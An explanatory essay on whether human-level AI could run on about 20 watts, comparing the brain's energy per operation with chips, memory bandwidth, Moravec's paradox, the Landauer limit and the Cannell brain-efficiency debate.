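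The clearest examples of large differences are probably in mental arithmetic. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) considers prodigies who can easily multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. One explanation it discusses is that everyone's brain has the capacity to do this, but some people are better at using it. If so, most people's brains have a lot of computing power that they can't apply to arithmetic.

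### Cannell and von Neumann

Jacob Cannell, who argues that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, had mentioned von Neumann as one of these rare calculators. A reader replied that von Neumann was evidence against this view, because von Neumann showed that a human brain could be "orders of magnitude more productive" on about the same energy. The reader also suggested that humans are the first species intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation. In that case, we might be the least intelligent species that could have done so, and our abilities would be poor evidence of what brains can achieve.

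Cannell agreed that this account of human origins would leave the limits of biology open, but rejected the claim about von Neumann. He had used the example only to show that a brain can learn reasonably efficient circuits for arithmetic, which evolution never selected for. He did not consider von Neumann evidence that brains can be orders of magnitude more productive.

Neither of them measured productivity, and Shockley's calculation shows why von Neumann's list of discoveries can't settle the question. They were also talking about different things. Cannell's case concerns the brain's physical efficiency and the circuits it uses for ancient tasks such as vision. He explicitly leaves out the methods people learn for doing science, and accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. A brain could therefore be close to the physical limit of energy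 efficiency and still gain a lot from better methods of thinking.

All human brains have the same kinds of neurons, with much the same speed and arrangement, so the differences between people show only what fairly small variations on one basic design can do. A machine with a very different design might do much better or much worse. Brains vary more between species. According to Scientific American, a cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no smarter. Extra tissue, and the power to run it, can evidently achieve very little without the right organisation.

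Von Neumann also had more ability at the same power, whereas a phone would need the same ability at less power. To get from one to the other, a designer would have to trade some of that ability for lower power, and no comparison of healthy people's test scores shows that this is possible. Anatole France is a more relevant example, since he won a Nobel Prize with a brain that probably used only 12 to 15 watts.

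## Moravec's paradox and the cost of abstract reasoning

A machine could run on less power than the brain if abstract reasoning takes little computation and people are bad at it. The best-known case for this comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. AI researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

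*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how this pattern surprised the field. Early programs proved theorems and solved calculus problems about as well and as fast as college freshmen. Then, in the early 1970s, laboratories attached cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991, two desk-sized computers played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could build only complex, unreliable machines to move the pieces.

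Moravec explained the difference by evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move well to survive, so large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are poorly organised. Arithmetic is the extreme case. According to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, another of his essays, a person doing a sum on paper uses tens of billions of neurons to handle about one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits would do a trillion calculations a second.

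A skill's age can't fully explain the paradox. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that getting better at the skill must also have helped an animal to survive and reproduce. He suggests that the refined skills look easy because people judge difficulty by how far the best performers exceed everyone else, and evolution leaves little variation in the skills it has refined most. The wide differences between people at chess and mental arithmetic would then be a sign that human brains do both inefficiently.

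*Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* separates two claims that people now use the paradox to make. Moravec's own claim was that reasoning needs little computation, while perception and movement need a lot. The looser modern version is that tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Only Moravec's claim supports the case for low-power AI, because a task can be easy to automate and still need a lot of computation. Erdil, for instance, expects some intellectual work to be automated early partly because AI systems can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

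### How little computation chess needs

Chess offers the best evidence that people reason inefficiently. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, rated Deep Blue's chess chips as equal to a general-purpose computer doing 3 trillion instructions a second. Scaling up from the retina, he estimated that the whole brain could do 100 trillion, and concluded that Kasparov used about a thirtieth of his brain's potential for chess. A thirtieth of the brain's 20 watts is two thirds of a watt. Moravec calculated the thirtieth from his estimate of the brain rather than measuring it, so it depends on that estimate being right. He thought the fraction was plausible and took this as support for the estimate.

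Later programs needed much less computing power. In 2003 Deep Junior drew a match with Kasparov on a computer about a hundredth as fast as Deep Blue. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, whereas Deep Blue had examined 200 million. McCarthy had predicted that a better understanding of the game would bring this kind of reduction.

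The phone example also helps check Paul Christiano's remark, quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, that superhuman chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes's check compared only sizes and ignored that a chess program may run its network on tens of thousands of positions a second. If each of a bee's billion synapses receives one spike a second, its brain handles a billion synaptic events a second, while the phone's processor ran at about half a billion cycles a second. Although a cycle isn't equivalent to a synaptic event, grandmaster-level chess seems to take roughly as much computation as a bee's brain does, which is still remarkable but less extreme than Christiano's claim.

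He also suggests that a crow-sized mind designed for science might do it better than people. If so, a phone would have enough computing power for scientific research. But a chess position fits in 32 bytes, whereas a biologist has to decide what to measure, which results to believe and which of many possible causes to take seriously.

Byrnes describes two schools of thought about how far a machine could improve on the brain. One expects dramatic gains, because evolution barely selected for skill at writing code or inventing technology. The other expects machines to stay less efficient than the brain for a long time, because evolution has filled the brain with finely tuned machinery. He mostly rejects the second view and has little sympathy for the first. When people propose a better structure for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does something better.

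### Reasoning without the rest

In *Mind Children*, Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older knowledge of perception and movement supports it. If he is right, a machine built to reason without that knowledge might not reason effectively.

Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill. The programs that made it seem to need little computation, such as the 1970s planner STRIPS, worked in small, closed worlds and failed outside them because they had no common sense. Moravec knew this in 1991, when he wrote that reasoning programs worked from small amounts of clear and correct information that people had prepared, and that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. In his later essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he called computers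 "shallow bowls" compared with the depth of human thought.

By contrast, *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that something could be intelligent without any knowledge of the physical world. It also argues that a system could in theory acquire physical intuition without a body, though a body would make this much easier.

Language models give some support to both sides. They have learned to reason about bicycles and antibiotics without touching either, so a body isn't necessary. But they needed billions of parameters and enormous amounts of text, while STRIPS ran on the computers of the 1970s. The early programs needed little computation partly because they left out the knowledge that open-ended reasoning requires. A designer may be able to leave out the brain's control of the hands, but probably not most of what a person knows about the world.

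### The price of a discovery

Machine perception has turned out to need less power than Moravec's paradox might suggest. Phones recognise their owners' faces and transcribe speech without a data centre. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a model that takes in both images and text ran steadily on a Raspberry Pi with an added AI chip, drawing 6.7 watts on average.

Research-level reasoning costs far more. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes prove who sent a message, and HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size by exploiting an overlooked symmetry in the lattice, a regular grid of points, that underlies the scheme. For the smallest version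 of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Several copies of the model worked for about 60 hours, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. At Anthropic's prices, the work cost about $100,000.

That price also covers chips, staff and buildings, so it is a poor guide to energy use. But if 1% of it paid for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the search would have used 10,000 kilowatt-hours, at an average of about 170 kilowatts, or as much power as 8,000 human brains. The gap looks smaller in energy than in power. One brain uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year, so 10,000 kilowatt-hours would run one researcher's brain for 57 years. Nobody knows how many years cryptographers would have needed to find the same flaw, and the ones who reviewed HAWK had missed it.

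A second attack, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, cost about the same. During that attack, the model wrote a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person thinking three words a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 35 years to produce that much text. Much of the expense therefore comes from the amount of reasoning, and a method that needed fewer steps would be cheaper on the same hardware.

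### Waste and search

Some of the work in the AES project was clearly wasted. In the first runs, the model concluded that nobody could improve on existing attacks and gave up. It began to look for new ideas only after a researcher told it that models fail at such problems because they don't try. In the HAWK project, one copy of the model rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, says that the HAWK attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

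A simple solution can still take a long search to find. The experts who reviewed HAWK had access to the same tools but did not find the attack. Part of the effort of research goes into ideas that fail, and no method can avoid all of them, because finding out which ideas work is part of the research.

The clearest way to separate waste from necessary search would be to give each new generation of models the same research problem and record the cost. This is hard because later models may have been trained on the published solution. The HAWK attack also has no earlier cost to compare against, because Anthropic reports that a year before, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

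Experiments show that practice can reduce the computation a language model needs for routine tasks. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini written rules distilled from practice on similar tasks, then switched off its step-by-step reasoning. On four benchmarks, the rules recovered between 55% and all of the improvement from reasoning, and cut the number of tokens the model wrote by a factor of 2.9 to 4.5. On two of the benchmarks, the model did better with the rules than with reasoning, because a rule based on 50 practice episodes was more reliable than working out each answer from scratch.

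The mice that learned a maze made a similar saving, and lost it when researchers blocked their route. Stored rules help only with familiar kinds of problems, and the reasoning that produces them takes energy. An AI that did original research would often face unfamiliar problems, as the mice did when they met the blocked route. Stored skills could let it do much of its work with little energy, but it would still need energy-intensive search.

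Even large gains in efficiency would leave a small machine slow. If better methods cut the energy used by the HAWK search a hundredfold, roughly the gain in chess from Deep Blue to Deep Junior, the search would take 100 kilowatt-hours on the assumptions above. A 20-watt laptop with enough memory and the efficiency of a data centre would need about seven months to run it, which is much longer than 60 hours but much shorter than a human career.

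### Robots in 2026

Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots in about 2000 to 2010. He thought they would need a billion operations a second to cross rough ground, climb stairs and handle most objects. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, does about 250 trillion, and robots still can't do all of these things reliably. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' humanoids could manage any stairs or doorway. Hurst answered "Not reliably", and Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved.

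Several roboticists blame robots' difficulty with physical tasks on poor control of force. Most current systems learn which positions to move through, and the videos they learn from don't record how hard a person pushes or grips. A robot can compensate by moving slowly, but not when the task involves something delicate. Russ Tedrake of MIT says the machines are already very capable when a person operates them remotely, so they mainly need a better controller. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) is more critical of the hardware. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and no robot hand yet matches its combination of sensitivity, strength and durability.

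Still, progress has become fast. The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of household tasks, such as using a key, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's robots learned many of them, most with less than nine hours of training data per task, and succeeded 52% of the time on average. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen.

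The programs that control robots vary widely in size. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) describes an obstacle-avoidance controller with only 4.9 million parameters, which takes a fifth of a millisecond per step on a workstation graphics card. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) is a 256-million-parameter model for guiding drones that runs on an onboard computer drawing at most about 60 watts.

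Handling objects takes more power. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026), π0.5, a model with about three billion parameters, controlled a real robot arm, making about five decisions a second on either a Jetson Thor or an RTX 4090. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) lists the Thor as rated at 130 watts, more than six times the power of the brain.

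The best robot controllers are now general language models running in data centres. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. But these models are slow. In *HexaShell* (2026), where a language model controls robots by writing code, each request to the model took about 16 seconds. That is fast enough to plan how to clear a table but not to catch a falling glass. Saved skills helped here too, cutting the reasoning tokens per task by 44%.

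A robot arm can run on 130 watts, while the HAWK search needed a data centre. These figures are not enough to reverse Moravec's claim about computation, because the two systems are not equally good at their jobs. The model that attacked HAWK did something that experts had failed to do, whereas the robots fail at about half of the chores they attempt. Nobody yet knows how much computation it would take to fold towels as reliably as a person does. For a laptop that only has to do abstract reasoning, this uncertainty matters less than how much computation the reasoning takes.

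### The choice of tasks

Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a broad sample of tasks and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for AI. Researchers concentrate on tasks where people and AI differ. Tic-tac-toe and judging the brightness of an image are easy for both, so nobody discusses them. Predicting hit songs and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both, and few serious researchers work on them. Leaving out both kinds of task makes it seem that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines.

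Defenders can reply that Moravec never meant to describe every possible task. He was struck that chess, which people had considered a summit of intellect, took less computation than picking up the pieces. Narayanan's objection doesn't refute that observation, but we would need separate evidence to conclude that science, or any other task that looks hard, also takes little computation.

Erdil's version has been a better forecast. In December 2024 he expected AI to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics. By July 2026, according to Anthropic, AI had settled two well-known mathematical problems, the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, and had also done work in cryptography. Narayanan had written in January that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such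 as science was still very much unsolved, and that superhuman reasoning was a myth. The mathematical results count against his claim about superhuman reasoning, at least in fields where a proof or a program can confirm an answer. They fit fairly well with his suggestion that AI reasons best where it can get quick and accurate feedback.

Physical Intelligence instead attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. People have written down a great deal of mathematics, but nobody posts instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone knows how and no one can put it into words. The company's own results support this explanation. When it trained an ordinary vision-and-language model on the same household tasks, without first giving it broad experience of robot movements, the model completed none of them. If this explanation is right, machines learned to reason before they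 learned to fold laundry because textbooks already existed, and that order is not evidence that reasoning takes little power.

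## Energy per operation in neurons and in silicon

The power human-level AI would need on a chip depends on how many operations it performs each second and how much energy each one takes. Nobody knows how many operations it would need, but we can compare the energy of one operation in a neuron and on a chip, and the energy that people and language models use to produce a word.

### A synaptic event and a multiplication

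The brain's basic operation is a synaptic event, the arrival of one spike at one synapse. To estimate its energy, Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, takes 100 trillion synapses and an average of 0.7 spikes a second, which makes 70 trillion events a second. On 20 watts, each event uses

20 W ÷ (7 × 10¹³ events per second) ≈ 0.3 picojoules,

where a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. The brain therefore gets about 3.5 trillion events from a joule, or 35 trillion if it has ten times as many synapses.

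The nearest equivalent on a chip is multiplying a parameter by an input and adding the result to a running total. In a survey of 170 AI chips, Olin-Ammentorp found that most performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule. Some chips that use four-bit or eight-bit numbers came close to that figure or passed it.

Chipmakers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so their figures must be halved to compare them with synaptic events. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 3 quadrillion eight-bit operations a second on up to 700 watts, equivalent to about 2 trillion synaptic events per joule. The newer B200 reaches the equivalent of about 4.5 trillion events per joule with four-bit numbers. *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, cites a research chip that reaches 88 trillion operations per joule, equivalent to 44 trillion events.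 By this measure, the most efficient silicon has caught up with the brain in energy efficiency.

The brain's energy per event is uncertain because it depends on how often neurons fire. Byrnes thinks 0.1 spikes a second is a better average than 1. At that rate, the brain handles 10 trillion events a second, using 2 picojoules for each, so the H100 is about four times as efficient per operation.

It is also unclear how much computation an event performs. Cannell thinks it equals between one and ten simple arithmetic operations. Byrnes accepts an estimate of one, and mentions a model of cortical neurons in which synapses do little more than the logical operations AND and OR, which would take far less computation than arithmetic. Olin-Ammentorp concedes that treating an event as a multiplication leaves out a lot.

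A larger problem is that these chip figures are peak ratings. They assume that the numbers to be multiplied are already on the chip.

### Six joules a word

People speak at about 200 words a minute, or one word every 0.3 seconds. At 20 watts, the brain uses 6 joules in that time. Fast speakers use about 4 joules per word and slow ones about 12.

Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public benchmarks of 12 language models running on Nvidia's data-centre chips. He counted two tokens per word and found that the models used clearly less energy per word than people do. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured about 1.72 joules for each additional token, or about 3.4 joules per word at the same conversion rate.

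A speaker's brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body upright. Olin-Ammentorp counts all of the brain's energy because a person can't switch those functions off. If half of that energy went to functions a machine could leave out, the brain's figure would fall to 3 joules and the models' advantage would shrink.

Word count is also a poor measure of thought. A person may think for an hour before saying one sentence, and a language model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a short answer. The comparison works best for ordinary conversation, where both produce words at a steady rate. We can't use it to estimate how much energy either would need to make a scientific discovery.

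An H100 uses little energy per word only because it generates text for many users at once. The chip still draws hundreds of watts, compared with the brain's 20.

### The von Neumann bottleneck

Most computers follow the design that von Neumann described in 1945, with the memory in one place and the processor in another. Everything the processor works on has to travel between them, and engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. A language model that writes for one person runs into it at every token:

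1. The parameters start in memory chips outside the processor. The processor has faster memory of its own, but this needs six transistors for each bit and takes up too much space to hold a large model. An H100 has 80 GB of external memory and a main on-chip cache of only 50 megabytes.
2. The processor fetches a block of parameters. Each bit takes energy, because the memory has to charge or discharge the wires that carry it.
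3. The processor multiplies each parameter by an input and adds up the results.
4. It then needs the space for other parameters, so it overwrites the block with the next one. It continues until it has gone through the whole model and produced a token.
5. The next token depends on the one it has just produced, so the processor can't start on it any earlier. It goes back to the first block and fetches everything again.

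The essay *memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in ai* describes a model with 1.6 trillion one-byte parameters, spread over 20 H100s. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the parameters takes 27 milliseconds. The chips therefore do useful arithmetic only 0.2% of the time and spend the rest waiting for parameters.

*Any-Rate* estimates that when an efficient chip serves one user, reading memory takes nearly all the energy per token and arithmetic takes at most 0.2%. Halving the energy used for arithmetic would therefore save at most 0.1% of the total.

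The brain avoids most of the traffic between memory and processor because its synapses both store connection strengths and compute with them. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell points out that the brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as neurons. It therefore moves about 10,000 times less data over long distances than a computer that fetches every connection's strength from memory.

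### Sharing each fetch

Data centres reduce the cost of fetching by batching. If 64 people are waiting for their next token, the processor can fetch each parameter once and use it 64 times. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula, in which *b* is the number of requests in the batch:

E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

*k* is the energy needed to fetch the parameters once, and *m* is the energy used separately for each request. For a model with 8 billion one-byte parameters, *k* is about 0.24 joules if reading each bit takes 3.7 picojoules, as *Any-Rate* assumes. The arithmetic in *m* takes about 0.004 joules at the H100's peak efficiency. Serving one user therefore takes about 0.24 joules per token, while serving 64 users at once takes about 0.008 joules per token for each user, about a thirtieth as much. Real savings are smaller because the processor also has to fetch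 a separate record of each conversation.

Large batches can save more energy than efficient memory. *TokenJoule* (2026) modelled a large language model on graphics chips with different kinds of memory. GDDR7 needed 1.4 times as much energy per bit as the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) normally used in data-centre chips, but had room for larger batches of requests. When users accepted fewer than 20 tokens a second, chips with GDDR7 produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as chips with HBM. When users wanted faster output, batches had to stay small, and HBM was more efficient.

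A phone normally generates one token at a time for one person, so it cannot share a fetch among several users. The essay on economies of scale estimates that running a large model alone at a reasonable speed might cost a thousand times what a data centre would charge.

A phone can recover part of this loss by working on several drafts of an answer at once, or by guessing a few tokens ahead and checking them together, so that each fetch is used several times. This helps most with tasks that divide into independent attempts, and less with a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last. The brain also serves only one person, but it is efficient without batching.

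### Reading 8 gigabytes or 59 terabytes

How much power a single user needs depends mainly on how much data the processor reads per token and how much energy reading each bit takes. Estimates of the energy per bit differ. *LLMET* (2026) uses 5.74 picojoules per bit for a recent kind of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 6.6 for LPDDR5, a memory common in phones, though its LPDDR5 figure comes from an older kind of HBM. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) uses about 20 picojoules per bit for LPDDR5.

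With the lowest figure, 3.7 picojoules, reading an 8 GB model once takes

8 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits × 3.7 picojoules ≈ 0.24 joules.

To write 200 words a minute at two tokens per word, the machine has to do this 6.7 times a second, which takes 1.6 watts. The table repeats the calculation for larger amounts of data.

| Data read for each token | Energy per token at 3.7 picojoules per bit | Power at 200 words a minute | Power at 20 picojoules per bit |
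|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 0.24 joules | 1.6 watts | 8.5 watts |
| 100 GB | 3 joules | 20 watts | 110 watts |
| 59 TB | 1,750 joules | 12 kilowatts | 63 kilowatts |

These figures cover only memory reads, so a real machine would need more power. Even so, a phone with efficient memory could read an 8 GB model at the speed of speech. Reading 100 GB, Byrnes's higher limit for what a person knows, would take at least 20 watts, as much as a brain uses. Reading 59 TB, the lowest total given by the usual synapse count at 4.7 bits per synapse, would take almost 600 times as much power.

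Keeping the 59 TB in flash storage would use even more energy. *SSD Offloading for LLM Mixture-of-Experts Weights Considered Harmful in Energy Efficiency* (2025) estimates that reading flash takes 102 picojoules per bit, so reading all 59 TB for each token would take about 48,000 joules. At 4 GB a second, each token would take about four hours.

A brain-like machine wouldn't have to read every synaptic strength for each word, though. At 0.7 spikes a second, only about a fifth of the brain's synapses receive a spike while a person says a word. If a chip could fetch only the strengths of those synapses, each fetch would take 17 picojoules (4.7 bits at 3.7 picojoules per bit), about 60 times what the brain uses for the entire synaptic event. The chip would need about 1.2 kilowatts to match the brain's rate of synaptic events. In practice it would need more, because memory chips deliver data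 in blocks and can't efficiently fetch five bits at a time.

The brain's remaining energy advantage over a conventional computer therefore comes mostly from storing data where it computes. To match the brain on 20 watts, a designer needs either a much smaller model or a chip that also computes where the data are stored.

### Is a gaming card's bandwidth enough?

Byrnes and Cannell disagree about whether memory bandwidth would prevent a gaming PC from running a human-level mind. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that an RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 GB a second. If a person's knowledge takes up 10 GB, the card could read all of it 100 times a second. He says he has no tight argument that this is enough for human-speed thought, but considers it very likely, especially since most memories seem to be inactive at any given moment. At his later limit of 100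 GB, the rate falls to 10 times a second.

Cannell regards the same 1,000 GB a second as very little. A graphics chip of 2022 could do up to 1,000 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, whereas computation and memory access are roughly balanced in the brain. He estimates that 100 trillion synaptic events a second, with about a byte fetched for each, would require 100 TB a second. This is a hundred times the card's bandwidth, so he estimates that a hundred cards would be needed.

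He adds that graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply complete blocks of numbers. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so the blocks would be mostly zeros. He estimates that running a brain-sized network this way would take 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

Each man's calculation follows from how far he thinks an efficient machine could compress the information stored in the brain's synapses. A working system with human abilities and a small memory would settle this question, but better measurements of bandwidth can't.

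Even if Byrnes is right about the gaming PC, his calculation doesn't apply to a laptop. At 3.7 picojoules per bit, reading 1,000 GB a second takes about 30 watts, which is more than the whole brain uses. A machine limited to 20 watts could read 10 GB at most 67 times a second, and that would leave no power for arithmetic. Cannell's 100 TB a second would take about 3 kilowatts.

### The least energy for erasing a bit

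These figures describe current chips, which may improve. Physics sets one firm limit, which Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived in 1961. Erasing one bit releases at least

E = k_B T ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Before the erasure, a memory cell could hold either 0 or 1, and afterwards it holds 0 whatever it held before. The laws of physics don't allow that difference to vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings as heat.

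At room temperature, the Landauer limit for erasing one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, express it as 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule and describe it as far beyond current hardware. They add that it applies to machines that reuse their memory. A machine with a supply of blank memory could delay using energy for erasure, but blanking that memory would already have taken energy.

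A synaptic event uses about 100 million times the Landauer limit for one bit, and reading a bit from memory uses more than a billion times that limit. Judging by these ratios alone, both neurons and chips appear to have enormous room to become more energy efficient.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain uses about a million times more energy per operation than the physical minimum. Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of that minimum, given its size, and he gives three reasons why the basic formula underestimates it.

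The first is reliability. According to Cannell, a switch that uses only the Landauer minimum fails about half the time because of random heat. At about six times the minimum, it still fails once in a hundred operations. He therefore puts the practical energy of a reliable bit at about 56 times the minimum.

His second reason is that a synapse does more than flip one bit. He compares it to a device that multiplies two quantities by letting charged particles flow, and such a device needs many particles to average out the noise. He estimates that eight-bit precision requires about 100,000 particles. For the whole brain, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt.

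He also argues that wires use energy along their whole length. He treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) long, each of which has to copy the bit from the one before. Sending the brain's signals along its axons and dendrites would then take about another watt. He puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so he sees little room for a conventional machine of the same size to do much better.

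Cannell expects that chips and software modelled on the brain will eventually run a human-level mind on about 10 watts. He estimates that running such a mind a thousand times faster than a human one would take about 10 kilowatts.

He thought each mind would take up to a kilowatt on the graphics chips of 2021. That figure assumed batching, with about 1,000 chips together storing one brain-sized network and running 1,000 copies of it. Running just one copy would still take enough chips to store the whole network.

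### The rebuttals

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that Cannell had confused physical limits with engineering difficulties. A reliable bit may need a lot of energy to hold it in place, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally could take only about a twenty-thousandth of the energy that Cannell assigned to the synapse.

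Moving a bit requires no minimum energy. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy.

Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat. Reversible computers, which recover that energy, may never be practical, and hardly anyone works on them. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation". The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it also makes it easier for a future inventor to get around the limit by building a different kind of machine.

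Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, impressed by Cannell's analysis, then offered money to anyone who checked it. Under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, one commenter pointed out that a synapse releases about 10,000 transmitter molecules to pass on a spike and then has to collect them, while the neuron pumps thousands of ions back across its membrane. The commenter asked how such a process could be anywhere near the limit. Cannell answered that a synapse can multiply precisely only by using many particles.

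Cannell's answer depends on a synapse having eight bits of precision. Each extra bit requires about four times as many particles, so a synapse with 4.7 bits, as measured in rat hippocampus, would need only about a hundredth as many. Cannell mentions this measurement but argues that learning requires more precision than using what has been learned.

The clearest counterexample came from a contestant called spxtr, who calculated the heat lost in 100 metres of ordinary commercial coaxial cable. If one watt of signal enters, 94 milliwatts come out at the other end, enough to carry about 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit per millimetre, whereas Cannell had given about 10 as the lower bound. The cable is far too thick to fit on a chip, and the wires on real chips do lose 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, but the example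 shows that the bound isn't a law of physics.

Byrnes explained why chips lose so much energy in their wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chipmakers use the higher voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a voltage nearly a thousand times higher than the wire needs loses up to a million times more energy than necessary.

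Byrnes describes several possible remedies, such as adding a tiny voltage converter to each transistor or replacing transistors with microscopic mechanical switches that respond to lower voltages. He thinks these ideas are sound in principle, and researchers have demonstrated some of them in laboratories. But he doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon, and a group at IBM seems to have abandoned one of the converter designs.

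In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (July 2023), Gietelink Oldenziel awarded prizes to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested testing the bound on a cable. Gietelink Oldenziel described himself as a layman and gave the prizes for new technical arguments, so the result isn't an expert verdict. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but he now thought the model of wires as rows of segments was probably invalid.

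The critics have the better argument about physics. It affects Cannell's near-term estimate for chips less, since Byrnes also expects wires to keep losing energy at roughly today's rate for some time. The disagreement also matters less for a 20-watt chip, because neither view gives a reason to expect today's laptop chips to do the brain's work at that power. If Cannell is right, engineers can match the brain on 20 watts only by copying its layout closely, and a phone would have almost no margin. If his critics are right, physics would allow a machine that does the same work on much less power, but nobody yet knows how to manufacture one.

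### Mortal computation

In his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Geoffrey Hinton raised the possibility that low power also has a drawback unrelated to physical limits.

A digital chip uses enough energy to make every 0 and 1 unmistakable. As a result, two chips of the same design give the same answers, and anybody can copy a trained network from one to the other. Hinton calls such a network immortal because it survives the loss of any particular machine.

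An analog chip can save energy by giving up this certainty. It might represent an input as a voltage and a parameter as how easily a component conducts electricity, rather than as strings of bits. The current through the component is then the product of the two, and currents that meet in one wire add together.

No two components are exactly alike. As the network learns, it adjusts to the flaws of its own chip and may even come to rely on them, so the same settings would work badly on a chip with different flaws. What the network learned is lost when the chip breaks, so Hinton calls this mortal computation. He suggested that it might be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts.

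This casts doubt on the premise that what matters in the brain is computation, which another material could perform. Hinton accepts that silicon can think, but the popular argument also requires that thinking be separable from the machine, so that people could download a mature algorithm and its learned parameters to laptops they already own. If intelligence on 20 watts has to be mortal, the brain is evidence for a device that someone must build for the purpose and train individually, much as each child has to be taught.

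It would also make such devices less dangerous. A thief would have little use for the settings of one device, and nobody could make 130,000 copies overnight. One mortal network can still learn from another's answers to examples, but this is much slower than copying a file and may not transfer everything.

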